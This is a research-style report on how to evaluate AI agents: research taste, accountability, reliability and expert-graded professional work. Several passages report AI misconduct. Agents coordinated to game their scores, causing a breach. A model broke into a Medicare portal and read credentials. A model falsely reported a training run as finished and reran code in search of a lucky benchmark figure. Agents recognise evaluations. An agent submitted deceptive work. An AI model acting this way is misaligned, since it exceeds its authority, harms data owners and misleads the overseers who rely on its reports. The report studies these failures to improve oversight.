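The experiment has all three conditions, but it concerns details of tools, such as a renamed field, which has no reason behind it that could lapse and no colleague who must agree to a change. MemDev-Bench has real project histories and a condition without memory, but no outdated version of the same history. A designer could combine the two by running all three conditions on real decisions whose reasons later lapsed. Scoring would be much easier than for the choice of what to work on, because whether a reason still holds is usually a matter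 of fact.

Enough cases are hard to find. Sandulu and colleagues examined 66 reversed decisions in public projects and found only two or three later decisions that still depended on a reversed one, although they searched thoroughly for unwritten links in only 30 of the 66. A benchmark designer who needs hundreds of cases would have to invent them or persuade companies to open their private archives. Models are also less likely to have seen those archives in training.

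## Learning good judgement from feedback

An agent can remember every decision in a project's history and still keep making bad ones. To improve, it has to learn from how its decisions turned out. Most tests of this ability use research work, because researchers constantly make choices that they can't settle by following a rule.

### Choosing a problem and choosing an experiment

Suppose Priya, a researcher at an AI company, wants language models to make fewer mistakes in arithmetic. Strategic taste is the judgement she needs to decide whether to spend the year on that problem or on making training faster. Tactical taste guides the smaller choices that follow, such as whether to change the training data or the training method first, when to drop an idea, and whether a two-point improvement is real or due to chance. She may learn from an experiment within days whether a tactical choice was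 good. The value of a strategic choice can take years to appear, and she never finds out what would have come of working on the problems she turned down.

A model may already have good taste when it is released because its training included a huge number of research papers. Developing taste means getting feedback on some choices and then choosing better in cases it hasn't seen. To measure that improvement, a designer needs to score the agent on new cases before the feedback and on different new cases afterwards, and compare it with a control agent that does the same work without feedback.

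Suppose an agent picks the better of two experiments 55% of the time. After a month of choosing experiments and hearing how they turned out, it scores 65%. A control agent that never hears the results still improves from 55% to 62% because it becomes familiar with the field. Feedback therefore accounts for (65 − 55) − (62 − 55) = 3 percentage points. The calculation is the same whichever memory design the agent uses to store its lessons.

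### The missing answer key

These scores depend on somebody knowing which experiment was better. Some tactical choices have a known answer. For *Act As a Real Researcher* (Wang, Lv and colleagues, 2026), researchers wrote 82 tasks that people find easy and agents tend to get wrong. The best agents scored 76.9% on the group of tasks that covers independent judgement, including recognizing a dead end. Most choices between promising ideas have no known answer, so designers ask experts, who disagree with each other.

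Suppose two experts compare the same pairs of research proposals and choose the same one 70% of the time. Assume that one proposal in each pair really is better, that each expert finds it with probability p, and that their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.70, which gives p ≈ 0.82.

If a benchmark used either expert's choices as its answer key, a perfect judge, which always picks the better proposal, would therefore score only about 82%. A model that copied that expert, mistakes included, would score 100%.

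Real experts can agree even less. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), 50 paid participants with graduate degrees and a background in computing or AI compared AI-written research reports. Two people who judged the same pair agreed 58% of the time, which by the same formula means that each was right about 70% of the time. A language model agreed with individual participants 68% of the time, close to the 70% expected of a perfect judge. But the 95% interval for the model's figure runs from 54% to 80%, so the model could be a perfect judge or one that is right only 60% of the time, little better than guessing.

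The assumption that the experts make mistakes independently is also doubtful. If both favour whatever topic is popular that year, they will often make the same mistakes, and a model with the same preference will look better than it is.

Using more experts can reduce the noise. *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste* (2026) proposes using the majority vote of expert raters as the answer key. If five experts are each right 70% of the time and err independently, their majority is right about 84% of the time. But voting can't remove a preference the experts share, and it helps much less when they hardly agree. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026), experts sorted research pitches into four grades. Their agreement was 0.047 on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

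### Citations, fashion and hindsight

TastyBench, a benchmark from December 2025, uses citations in place of experts. It contains 38 papers from early 2024 on training language models by reinforcement learning, all of which proposed new methods for maths, coding or reasoning. It ranks them by citation velocity, the rate at which each paper gained citations in its first 15 months. A language model reduced each abstract to its core idea and left out the results. The model under test compares these ideas in pairs, and its choices produce a second ranking. The model's score is the correlation between the two rankings.

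Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 did about equally badly, even when told that citations were the only goal. Longer summaries of the papers' methods hardly helped. Gemini reached 0.525 when it could read each paper's whole introduction and methods section, but those sections often discuss the results. The designers concluded that the models did not have superhuman taste, but hesitated to claim that the models' taste was clearly worse than people's, partly because they consider citation velocity a flawed measure.

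The test also used only 38 papers, so a correlation has to exceed about 0.3 before it clearly differs from zero. Every paper had at least 20 citations, so the models ranked fairly successful ideas against one another and never had to spot a bad one.

Citations reflect an author's fame and a topic's popularity as well as the quality of the idea. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) describes a model trained on citations to predict which of two papers would have more impact. The model kept its advantage on pairs matched for author and institution, publication date and topic. Predictions improved with more data and a larger model, and the model also worked on later papers and on fields it had not trained on. So a model can learn something from citations besides fame, although a paper can also collect citations because it is easy to build on or because many people want to refute it.

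Another substitute is the work that researchers went on to do. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, gave six models the literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with what the same research communities published in 2026. The models reached only 18% of the human level at matching ideas. They chose the same tasks and methods as the communities but rarely the same concrete approaches, which suggests that they had more trouble developing a specific approach than finding a direction. But a research community can favour a fashionable subject over a better one, and a proposal on the better subject would then count as a miss.

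Measured results avoid the problem of fashion. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) uses 11,488 pairs of ideas from 724 benchmark leaderboards and asks models which idea in each pair scored higher. The scores give a clear answer, but only for ideas that somebody has tried, and only for goals that a leaderboard already measures.

A result can also mislead through hindsight, because good choices sometimes fail. Suppose one of Priya's ideas has a 60% chance of working and another has a 40% chance. She tries each once, and exactly one works. The chance that it is the better idea is

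0.6² / (0.6² + 0.4²) ≈ 69%.

An answer key that used only such single results would mark the better choice as wrong in 31% of these comparisons.

### Judging the next step

Anthropic tested its models' tactical taste on research sessions from January to March 2026, in which its staff worked with Claude on open-ended problems such as a training run that kept crashing. The company found 129 moments when the researcher had taken a detour before getting back on track. Claude models saw only the work before the detour and suggested a next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the suggestion or the researcher's choice was better. Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

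Anthropic chose moments when the researcher had made a poor choice, so Mythos Preview did not necessarily have better judgement than the researchers. Anthropic acknowledges that the comparison is not like for like. It also tested 127 moments when the researcher's choice had been strong, and there the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

We can combine the two results to estimate an overall win rate. If a tenth of a researcher's decisions were detours, a model that beat the researcher's choice on 64% of those and 20% of the rest would win about 24% overall. It would reach 50% only if about 68% of the decisions were detours. This estimate is rough because many decisions are neither detours nor strong moves, and a suggestion that did not win may have been just as good as the researcher's choice.

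The rise from 51% to 64% is better evidence than either figure alone, because both models were tested on the same moments. Still, each figure has a margin of error of eight or nine points. The judge may also favour suggestions that resemble its own, and nobody carried out the suggestions to see whether they worked.

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Tasteful Agent*, compared steps that agents had actually taken. They searched records of software and machine-learning tasks for forks, points where an agent could go in either of two directions. At some forks, one attempt went on to succeed and another failed. At others, a single agent took a wrong direction and later recovered. Their benchmark, Taste-Bench, has 502 of these forks. A model sees the work up to the fork and chooses a direction, then chooses again with the options in reverse order. It must be right both times, so random guessing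 would score 25%.

The best of 14 models, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 59.7%. The models averaged 62.3% when a decisive fact was already visible before the fork, but only 21.0%, about the same as guessing, when the evidence appeared only after more work. Longer reasoning did not help the two models tested with different amounts of it.

The models may lack the foresight that these late forks require, or the better direction may have been impossible to know in advance. Pan and colleagues tried to keep only forks whose outcomes clearly followed from the choice, and two human reviewers agreed with 98.8% of the answers when they had a clear preference. But the reviewers already knew the outcomes, so hindsight could have biased both their verdicts and the answer key in the same way.

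### Running the experiments

A test can carry out a model's choices and measure what they achieve. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) does this for eight AI research problems, such as selecting training data. The model under test only describes experiments and interprets the results. The same separate coding agent runs the experiments for every model, so a model gains nothing from being a better programmer. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours of computing time on one specialized chip.

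The main score, the compute multiplier, is the computing time an expert needs to reach a given result divided by the computing time the model needs. If the expert uses 40 hours of computing time and the model uses 20, the multiplier is 2. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts and used the best human attempt at each problem for the comparison. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with an interval from 1.15 to 4.37, at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost. The best models' multiplier has doubled roughly every three months since December 2025.

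Models' final results, regardless of how long they took, have improved far more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months. Recent models have therefore improved more at reaching good results quickly than at going far beyond them. Models were also worse than the experts at deciding which results to trust. The experts with the strongest runs first measured how much a result varied by chance, and later ignored improvements smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a result was due to chance.

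The clear scoring rule may account for some of the models' success. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the rule and the data that models normally use to check their progress on four problems, Claude Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four problems, the drop is not statistically significant. The experts in the comparison had worked with the rule, so 0.54 understates how the model would compare with people under equal conditions.

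TasteVal gives each model a problem, but *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) left more of the choice to the models. Six models each read seven recent papers on language technology, proposed five cheap follow-up experiments per paper, forecast the results and ranked the proposals. Each model did this once as a single researcher and once as a team. A separate agent then attempted all 415 experiments, including those ranked last. A normal project runs only the experiments people pick, so nobody learns what the others would have found.

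Three language models reviewed the results and judged 194 of the experiments to be sound, valuable and new. The agents' first choices matched the reviewers' favourite more often than random picks would have, but Kanke found no evidence that they did better than the experiments the agents had written down first. With only seven papers, he could have missed a modest benefit from the agents' rankings, and the reviewers' idea of value may be wrong. The agents also chose only among follow-ups to a given paper, which is a much narrower decision than Priya's choice of a year's work.

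### Twelve hours of feedback

*EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance's Seed research group, measures how much an agent improves while it works. Its 134 tasks cover science, software, optimization, office work, formal mathematics and games, and agents can spend at least 12 hours on each. An agent can test its work as it goes and submit it to a hidden grader, which returns a score or comments. In one run, an agent reconstructing a published analysis of a gravitational wave made 224 submissions in 12 hours and raised its score from 42.8 to 67.0, although only 27 submissions brought a meaningful improvement.

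The researchers define learning speed as the average gain in the first two hours. To compare models, they selected 18 tasks on which first attempts scored about equally low. Between GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026, learning speed rose about eightfold, and their trend line doubles about every three months. Similar starting scores make it less likely that newer models simply knew more, but they don't rule it out, because a model may know a technique that becomes useful only after the first attempt fails.

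An agent can also improve its best score by luck if it tries often enough. To check for this, the researchers compared one continuous 12-hour run of Claude Opus 4.8 with the best of six separate two-hour attempts on 17 tasks. The continuous run averaged 43.0 and the best of six reached 36.1, so keeping its experience helped the agent. But the short attempts had feedback too, so the comparison doesn't measure what the feedback itself contributed. Measuring that would require a control agent that works for 12 hours without the grader's replies.

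An agent can improve its score without learning better judgement. In the gravitational-wave task, the largest gain came when the agent adjusted its estimates of the masses involved, which are probably useful only for that task. An agent might also learn a general habit, such as changing one thing at a time and keeping the best version so far. To find out which it has learned, a designer would have to give the agent a new project and compare it with an agent that had not received the earlier feedback. EdgeBench's learning speed measures gains within a task, so it can't distinguish between the two kinds of learning.

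Pan and colleagues came closer to testing whether learned judgement carries over to new tasks. They trained a small open model, Qwen3.6-27B, on forks whose outcomes were known, then tested it on forks from other tasks, where its score rose from 30.0% to 47.9%. Most of the apparent improvement on the training tasks did not carry over. By a more lenient count, which doesn't require the same answer in both orders, the share of correct answers rose from 48.6% to 92.9% on the training tasks but only from 42.7% to 62.4% on new ones.

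Even the gain on new tasks may only partly reflect better judgement. The initial score of 42.7% is worse than a coin toss, and the benchmark counts unreadable answers as wrong, so the model may partly have learned to answer in the right format. A control model trained on the same questions without the outcomes would show how much of the gain came from this. The new tasks could also come from the same software projects as the old ones, because the researchers split the data by task, not by project.

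There is some evidence that tactical lessons from one research setting can help in another, at least when both involve AI experiments with a measured result. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026), by researchers at Amazon and several universities, uses records of more than 2,600 experiments in nine research settings. A model predicted which untried changes would work best, and the researchers tried its top choices. The best improvement they found was 15.8% larger when the model used lessons from earlier experiments in the same setting, and 11.6% larger when the lessons came from other settings. The records represent more than 171,000 hours of computing on specialized chips, far more experience than one research project could supply.

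### Whether taste will follow other abilities

Anthropic suggests that research taste may be "just another AI capability" that models fail at for a time and then master. Models used to be poor at explaining jokes and working out what another person believes, and both abilities improved. The company adds that every ability it can measure has followed the same upward curve, including less tangible ones such as code quality. The compute multiplier in TasteVal doubled and the citation-trained model improved with size and data, and both results fit this view. Jaffe and Sherburn point out that AI companies may not yet be training directly for experimental taste, in which case progress could speed up when they do.

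This argument relies on measurable abilities, which are also the easiest to train. The record is therefore less reassuring about strategic taste, which has no good measure yet. Anthropic admits that more computing power and data might not produce the judgement of a great researcher, and that getting past this limit could require a new idea, such as a different model design.

The argument for a different way of learning is that strategic choices provide little feedback. Distinguishing a method of choosing problems that succeeds 60% of the time from one that succeeds 70% takes about 350 results from each. A researcher who picks two problems a year makes only about 80 such choices in a 40-year career, and her reviewers may disagree about every one. If people still develop strategic taste, they must learn from more than a count of successes and failures. Priya's supervisor can explain why a project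 was doomed, and Priya can apply the explanation to a problem that looks quite different. Training by trial and reward may get much less from one explained failure, and more computing power wouldn't necessarily change that.

But AI systems can learn from more than one career. Thousands of copies can pool their results, and they can study far more of other people's failures than Priya will ever hear about. We also don't know how good human strategic taste is. When experts barely agree on which research pitches are promising, some of what looks like taste in a successful researcher may be luck.

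Researchers could test part of this disagreement without waiting years, by rerunning EdgeBench with less frequent or less consistent feedback. The agent could see one grade every few hours, or receive conflicting comments from several graders, and then be scored on a new project. If newer models still learned faster and applied what they had learned to the new project, that would support Anthropic's suggestion. If the three-month doubling disappeared, models would probably need a different way to learn strategic taste.

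## Accountability for the result

The finance director held Maya to account when he questioned her about the error in February's revenue and imposed a weekly check. Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor has to justify its conduct to a forum, such as a manager, a court, a parliament or a journalist. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

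This definition excludes some things that people often call accountability. Publishing records isn't enough, because no particular forum has to examine them. An explanation that the actor is free to withhold isn't enough either. Bovens also requires that the actor could face consequences, because that possibility separates being held to account from merely supplying information. The consequences can be informal, such as bad publicity, or can come from someone other than the forum, as when an ombudsman exposes waste and parliament puts pressure on the minister. The forum may also decide not to impose any.

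### Why a score cannot contain the relation

Maya and an agent could produce identical copies of the corrected revenue table. If the director finds something odd in Maya's copy on Monday, she will be there to answer for it. The agent's session ended on Friday, and nobody in the company has agreed to answer for its work. A grader that reads only the tables must give both the same score, even though the director can hold someone to account for only one of them. Reading the full record of the work would not reveal this difference, because Maya and the agent could have taken the same steps.

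Unlike the other abilities a job requires, accountability depends on contracts, laws and the people around the agent. A better test of the agent alone would therefore not show whether someone must answer for its work. Long-horizon judgement is a trait of the agent itself, although evidence about it is expensive to collect and arrives late.

Computing made accountability fragile long before AI agents existed. In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum describes four obstacles to it: many people contribute to one system, they accept bugs as inevitable, they blame the computer, and software companies own their products while disclaiming liability for them. Agents can make the first obstacle worse. Barres and colleagues describe an incident in July 2026 in which about 1,200 agents coordinated through an unsanctioned message board to game their scores,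 which led to a breach of the technology company Hugging Face.

Madeleine Elish describes a different failure in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, a human operator can absorb the blame for what an automated system did, even if she had little control over it. Suppose an agent makes 200 changes to the pipeline every day and Maya has to approve each one. At two minutes per change, the reviews would take six hours and forty minutes. At ten seconds per change, she could finish in about half an hour, but she would miss most mistakes and still be blamed for them.

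### What a test can observe

People who expect to answer for their work tend to behave in certain ways before anyone questions them. A test can look for the same conduct in an agent if it records the agent's actions as well as its output:

- Checking before claiming: the agent reruns the February load before it reports that the figure is right.
- Reporting errors: a step fails quietly, and the agent mentions this in its report.
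- Keeping a usable record: another engineer can explain and undo the change using only the agent's notes.
- Staying within authority: the agent could technically overwrite the revenue table without approval, and it doesn't.
- Asking when unsure: the agent asks a question when the instructions lack a necessary fact, and gets on with the work when they don't.

Testers cannot observe an agent bearing a loss, being dismissed or owing a legal duty. A test designer can write in the instructions that the agent will lose its access if the figures are wrong, but this only tests how the agent responds to a warning. The agent has no money of its own to pay for a mistake, and withdrawing it from service leaves the loss with the bicycle company.

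Training blurs the distinction slightly. A developer can penalize false reports during reinforcement learning, and the model may then make fewer of them, much as the threat of dismissal makes some employees more careful. But the developer is penalizing practice attempts, and a finance director harmed by a false report in real work cannot penalize the model.

### Three pieces of work that needed supervision

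Besides the survey of 18 staff, Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview contains several examples of poor conduct that a test could observe.

In the first example, a user asked for a tutorial on adapting graphics-processor optimizations to a different type of chip. Over a 38-turn conversation, the user caught four independent errors, and kept finding mistakes even after asking twice for a fact check. The tutorial's central argument was irrelevant to the systems in use, and one of the functions it described did not exist. The last error in Anthropic's list was a report that a training run had finished. When the user doubted this, the model found that it had mistaken the target amount of training for the amount completed. It was able to check the claim, but did so only after the user questioned it.

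In the second case, a user asked whether Anthropic's API accepts two user messages in a row. The model said yes, then switched to no, citing outdated documentation from memory. When the user asked it to try, the API accepted the messages. The model could have settled the question at the start with one request.

In the third example, the model was trying to speed up a program. After it finished improving the code, it ran about 160 more experiments on an unchanged version in search of a lucky measurement. Its notes gave a stable median of about 7.58 microseconds, but it recorded 7.473 as a new best. That is 1.4% faster, or about two standard deviations of the measurement noise. If the noise follows a normal distribution, about one run in 44 will be that fast by luck, and the chance of at least one such result in 160 runs is about 97%.

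The table shows what a grader that saw only the final output would probably have recorded.

| Work | Score for the final output | What the score leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Tutorial | Pass, if the user's corrections are in the final version | The user had to find the errors |
| Training run | Fail if the run is still unfinished, pass if it has finished since | The model reported completion too early |
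| Question about messages | Pass for the first and last answers, fail for the second | The model answered twice without checking |
| Faster program | 7.473 microseconds, if the grader accepts the reported best | The model reran the same code about 160 times |

A stricter grader could catch part of this by checking the tutorial's first draft and timing the program itself. But it would still give the same zero to an agent that falsely reports that a training run has finished and to one that says the run needs another day. The difference is large for a colleague, because the false report may lead her to build on an unfinished model.

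Anthropic found these examples by searching internal reports of problems, so they show that such failures happen but not how often. The company says several full-time employees have worked on problems like these for months. It does not believe that more persistent feedback or better ways to draw out the model's abilities would generally solve them.

### How dependable agents are

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured some of this conduct separately from how often agents succeed. They took four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and divided them into twelve measures:

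- Consistency covers whether an agent gets the same result, takes similar steps and uses similar resources when it repeats a task.
- Robustness covers how well it copes with failing tools, changed data formats and reworded instructions.
- Predictability covers how well its stated confidence matches its results.
- Safety covers how often it breaks a rule and how serious the violations are.

For each task, the score for consistent results is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that succeeds in all five runs scores 1, and so does one that fails in all five. Four successes out of five give 0.36, and three give 0.04. If an agent always fails at the same tasks, Maya can plan around it by doing those tasks herself, so it makes sense for constant failure to score 1.

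The researchers tested 15 models, released over about two years, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing and work with files. τ-bench is the customer-service test that preceded τ²-bench, and the researchers used only the 26 airline tasks that had passed a check for errors. Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also repeated the tests with reworded instructions, altered data formats and tools that failed 20% of the time.

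Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* shows agents' accuracy ranging from 16.7% to 80.0% and their overall reliability from 0.69 to 0.87. Most agents already score close to the maximum for handling tool failures, which leaves overall reliability less room to rise, so its narrower range doesn't prove that reliability has lagged. Comparing individual agents is more informative. One agent that succeeds 52.8% of the time has a reliability of 0.73, slightly lower than the 0.76 of an agent that succeeds only 27.6% of the time.

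Reliability has improved more slowly than accuracy, but it is uncertain how much more slowly. Fortune (2026) reported from the February preprint that reliability had improved half as fast as accuracy on GAIA, the general benchmark, and one-seventh as fast on customer service. Those ratios are hard to reconcile with the final version, in which Rabanser and colleagues find moderate reliability gains on customer service and barely any on GAIA. Between the two versions, they corrected an error that gave a consistency score of zero to any task with mixed results, and they stopped agents from getting GAIA's answers from a data file or copies online. Their general finding still held after these corrections and the addition of newer models, but the ratios may no longer hold.

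For someone supervising an agent, the most worrying result is that the agent's confidence can be little help in finding its mistakes. An agent that reports 80% confidence on every task and succeeds 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its supervisor can't tell which fifth of its work to check. Discrimination measures how often an agent was more confident about a randomly chosen success than about a randomly chosen failure. Guessing would score 0.5, and the most accurate agent on Princeton University's tracker scores 0.54.

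In *New Paper*, a plain-language account, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan give several reasons why they might be wrong that poor reliability is holding back the use of agents. One is that the way an agent fails may stop mattering if accuracy gets high enough. They estimate that high-stakes autonomous work would require a success rate between 99.9% and 99.999%, and they doubt that current kinds of agents will reach it. They also note that the trend in reliability, extended in a straight line, would reach 100% in three years, although they expect each tenfold reduction in failures to be as hard as the one before. Confirming even a 99.9% success rate with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 runs without a single failure.

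### Good conduct during a test

An agent may report its mistakes only when it expects somebody to check, whereas knowing that it is being tested doesn't let it solve a problem beyond its ability. EIN Presswire's *New GPT-5 Launch Exposes Australia's AI Safety Deficit* (2025), a press release, quotes an outside researcher who found that GPT-5 regularly reasoned about the purpose of evaluations. This made it harder to tell whether a model is honest in general or only to pass the test. A press release about an older model is weak evidence, but Claude Fable 5.2 also recognized the vending-machine simulation. The clue can be as small as a file path. In the reliability study, some paths contained GAIA's name until the researchers removed it.

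Suppose an agent reports every mistake when it recognizes a test and half of its mistakes otherwise. If it recognizes 80% of tests, it will report the mistake in 90% of all tests (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5). Its chance of reporting every mistake in 20 tests is then 12% (0.9²⁰), so a perfect record is fairly good evidence that an agent does not behave this way. If it recognizes 99% of tests, that chance rises to about 90%, and a perfect record is almost no evidence of how it behaves at work.

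Bad conduct in a test is still informative, since an agent that hides mistakes when it expects a check will probably hide them at other times too. Evaluators need records of ordinary work for evidence of good conduct, because there the agent has no test to recognize. Anthropic's examples came from such records.

### The Medicare hearing

In June 2026, an OpenAI model in an internal training and evaluation environment had to research public spending on medicines for skin diseases in the Australian state of Victoria. According to Infobae's *OpenAI dice que su respuesta ante la infiltración en la sanidad australiana* (2026), the model had trouble getting the data and broke into non-public parts of a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. It ran commands, read internal files and credentials, and wrote files. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the model had reached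 patients' records. A grader that checked only the spending figures would have missed the break-in.

On 6 October, a parliamentary committee in Sydney questioned Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer. The hearing closely matches Bovens's definition. The committee had summoned Kwon, so he had to answer its questions. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* reports that OpenAI learned of the breach in August and told the government on 10 September. Kwon had to justify the delay. He said the company had wanted to learn more of the facts first, and admitted that this was a mistake. ACS's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that the committee's chair called the incident "utterly unacceptable". The government is considering whether the breach broke Australian law and whether to make companies report such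 incidents.

OpenAI answered for the model's conduct, and the model took no part. The model's records could help explain what happened, but it can't pay compensation or commit OpenAI to informing governments sooner.

The hearing also showed how much a forum depends on the actor it is judging. Kwon agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered if OpenAI had not emailed the agency that runs Medicare. ACS reports that the company now spends more than $500,000 a day reviewing about 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, Kwon said that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests, which allowed it to alert the state of New South Wales to another breach within 48 hours. Without good records and prompt reports, a parliament may never learn that there is something to ask about, though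 these can't hold anyone to account by themselves.

### Testing, insuring and answering

The case for keeping accountability with people and companies is strong, because only they can owe a legal duty or bear a loss. But naming a responsible person is not enough. If Maya has to approve 200 changes a day and can't tell which are doubtful, her approval gives the finance director someone to blame for mistakes but very little protection against them.

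Testing the observable parts can improve that protection. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that companies set minimum scores for consistency and safety before they deploy an agent, with higher minimums for agents that work without human review. In their example, an agent that succeeds at 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable working alone. They also warn that companies could raise the scores without fixing the faults, and that an agent can be consistent and well calibrated while pursuing a goal its user doesn't want.

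Insurance could cover part of the bicycle company's loss from a wrong revenue table, even if nobody could establish who was at fault. The insurer would need to estimate how often an agent causes harm and how much each case costs. The reliability study calculates risk in a similar way, by multiplying the chance of a violation by its average severity. But *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that most agent failures are benign and a few are catastrophic, and these rare failures are hard to estimate from tests. If none of 130 runs (five for each of 26 customer-service tasks) ended in a catastrophe, the true rate could still be as high as about 2.3%, even assuming independent runs. Insurance also wouldn't help the finance director find out what went wrong, and a company that expects the insurer to pay may check the agent's work less carefully.

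The proposals therefore work best when they support a person who answers for the result. Maya can reasonably take responsibility for an agent's changes if the agent points out the doubtful ones, keeps a record she can follow and stops where its authority ends. A company could test this by planting ten mistakes in a day's changes, giving Maya an hour to review the changes, and counting how many mistakes she finds and can explain to the director. Repeating the test with another agent would show which agent's work she is better able to answer for.

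## Professional projects graded by people and rubrics

Anyone accountable for an agent's work has to decide whether it is good enough to use, and some benchmark designers now ask experienced professionals to make that decision. The designers give the agent a real assignment, with the brief and realistic files, and the result is judged by experts or against a detailed list of criteria. A person can reject an unusable report even if it passes every automatic test.

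### Comparing two pieces of work blind

OpenAI released *GDPval* in September 2025 (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). It covers 44 occupations, including nurses, lawyers and mechanical engineers. Professionals with an average of 14 years of experience created its 1,320 tasks. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the work the professional delivered. The published results come from 220 of the tasks, which take an expert nearly seven hours on average.

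Another expert in the same occupation reviews the request, the files and both unlabelled deliverables, then picks the better one or declares a tie. A model's score is the share of comparisons it wins or ties. Claude Opus 4.1 led at the benchmark's launch with 47.6%. Fortune (2025) reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 that December, and Li and colleagues cite an official OpenAI figure of 83.0% for GPT-5.4, released in March 2026.

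Ties count in the model's favour, so a score of 50% does not mean that it equals the professionals. If two equally good accountants tie on 10% of tasks and each win 45%, either would score 55%. The score also depends on how well one particular person did each task.

The comparison isn't perfectly blind either. OpenAI's models often used long dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name. An expert who recognizes the AI's work may judge it more harshly or more generously.

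Appearance also affects graders' verdicts. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors. When the researchers told it to check its work and view its pages as images before submitting them, its win rate rose by 5 percentage points. Some of that gain may come from better content, but the instructions added no professional knowledge.

Experts agreed with each other 71% of the time, counting half an agreement when one called a tie and the other picked a winner. Two people choosing at random among "better", "worse" and "equal" would score about 56%, so the experts' agreement is moderate. Each task had nine comparisons, so random disagreements largely average out.

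A win rate also doesn't show how bad the losses are. When other experts reviewed GPT-5's losing work, they most often called it acceptable but weaker than the professional's. They rated about 29% of it as bad or catastrophic, including about 3% as catastrophic. They preferred GPT-5's version after all in another 23% of cases.

Somebody has to find the bad work before using the rest. GPT-5 finished tasks about 90 times faster than the experts, but reviewing its work took an expert 109 minutes on average. If the expert redoes every task that the model loses, the expected time per task is

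model time + review time + (1 − win rate) × expert's time ≈ 4 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

compared with 404 minutes for an expert working alone. The speed-up shrinks from 90 times to 1.12 times. With GPT-4o, which won only 12.5% of comparisons, this procedure would take longer than doing the work without AI. The calculation leaves out the cost of a serious mistake that the reviewer misses.

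Patwardhan and colleagues also tested instructions cut to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find data in the files and how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse and had particular trouble working out the missing context. The standard version of GDPval gives the agent that context and a single attempt. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) acknowledges that a lawyer may need to talk to a client before deciding that a legal brief is the right thing to write.

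### What a paying client would accept

Human evaluators for the Remote Labor Index (RLI) compare an agent's work with what a professional delivered and decide whether a paying client would accept the agent's work. The Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs built the index from freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. In one project, a client wants a 3D model and realistic pictures of an existing engagement ring with its emerald-cut stone replaced by a marquise-cut one.

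The main score is the automation rate, the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best rate rose from 2.5% at launch to 15.8% with Claude Fable 5. Claude Opus 4.8 was next at 8.3%, followed by GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. On a project to design a ring, Fable 5's work looked much better than earlier attempts, but the prongs holding the stone still looked unprofessional.

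Better models account for only part of the rise. The newer agents had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent that criticized their work until it found the work satisfactory or the budget ran out. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project instead of the default $50. The designers set the higher limit because Fable 5 costs more to run, and they say they aim to measure what a model can realistically achieve.

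The Center for AI Safety also tried to replace the evaluators with a model that opens both deliverables and decides whether a client would accept the agent's version. The center set the model's threshold so that its overall verdict on four earlier agents matched people's, then used the model on two new agents.

| Agent | Accepted by people | Accepted by the model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four earlier agents together | 3.3% | about 3% |
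| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge still ranked the agents in nearly the right order, so it can help track which ones are improving. Its percentages were two to three times too high because checking this work requires the same skills as doing it. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was malformed. A judge has to open the 3D file and inspect the shapes to catch this, so one that can't reliably use the software will miss the deception.

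RLI also gives reason to doubt that task length is a good measure of difficulty. In GDPval, models won most often on tasks that take a person less than two hours, and less often as tasks got longer. In RLI, agents were no less successful on projects that had taken the professional longer. An agent may fail to transcribe music that a skilled person can transcribe quickly, yet finish in minutes coding work that would take a person hours. METR's time horizon for software tasks may therefore be a poor predictor of how well agents do freelance work in general.

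### Long lists of criteria and model judges

A rubric is a list of criteria that good work must meet. It lets a grader assess each piece of work separately and see which requirements the agent missed. AA-Briefcase, from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, combines rubrics with paired comparisons. *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026) describes four projects of several weeks each, with 91 tasks in total, in areas such as data science and corporate strategy. The agent must find what it needs among nearly 2,000 files, more than 3,500 emails and 25,000 chat messages, some of which contradict each other. Experts from companies such as Google and McKinsey wrote the projects.

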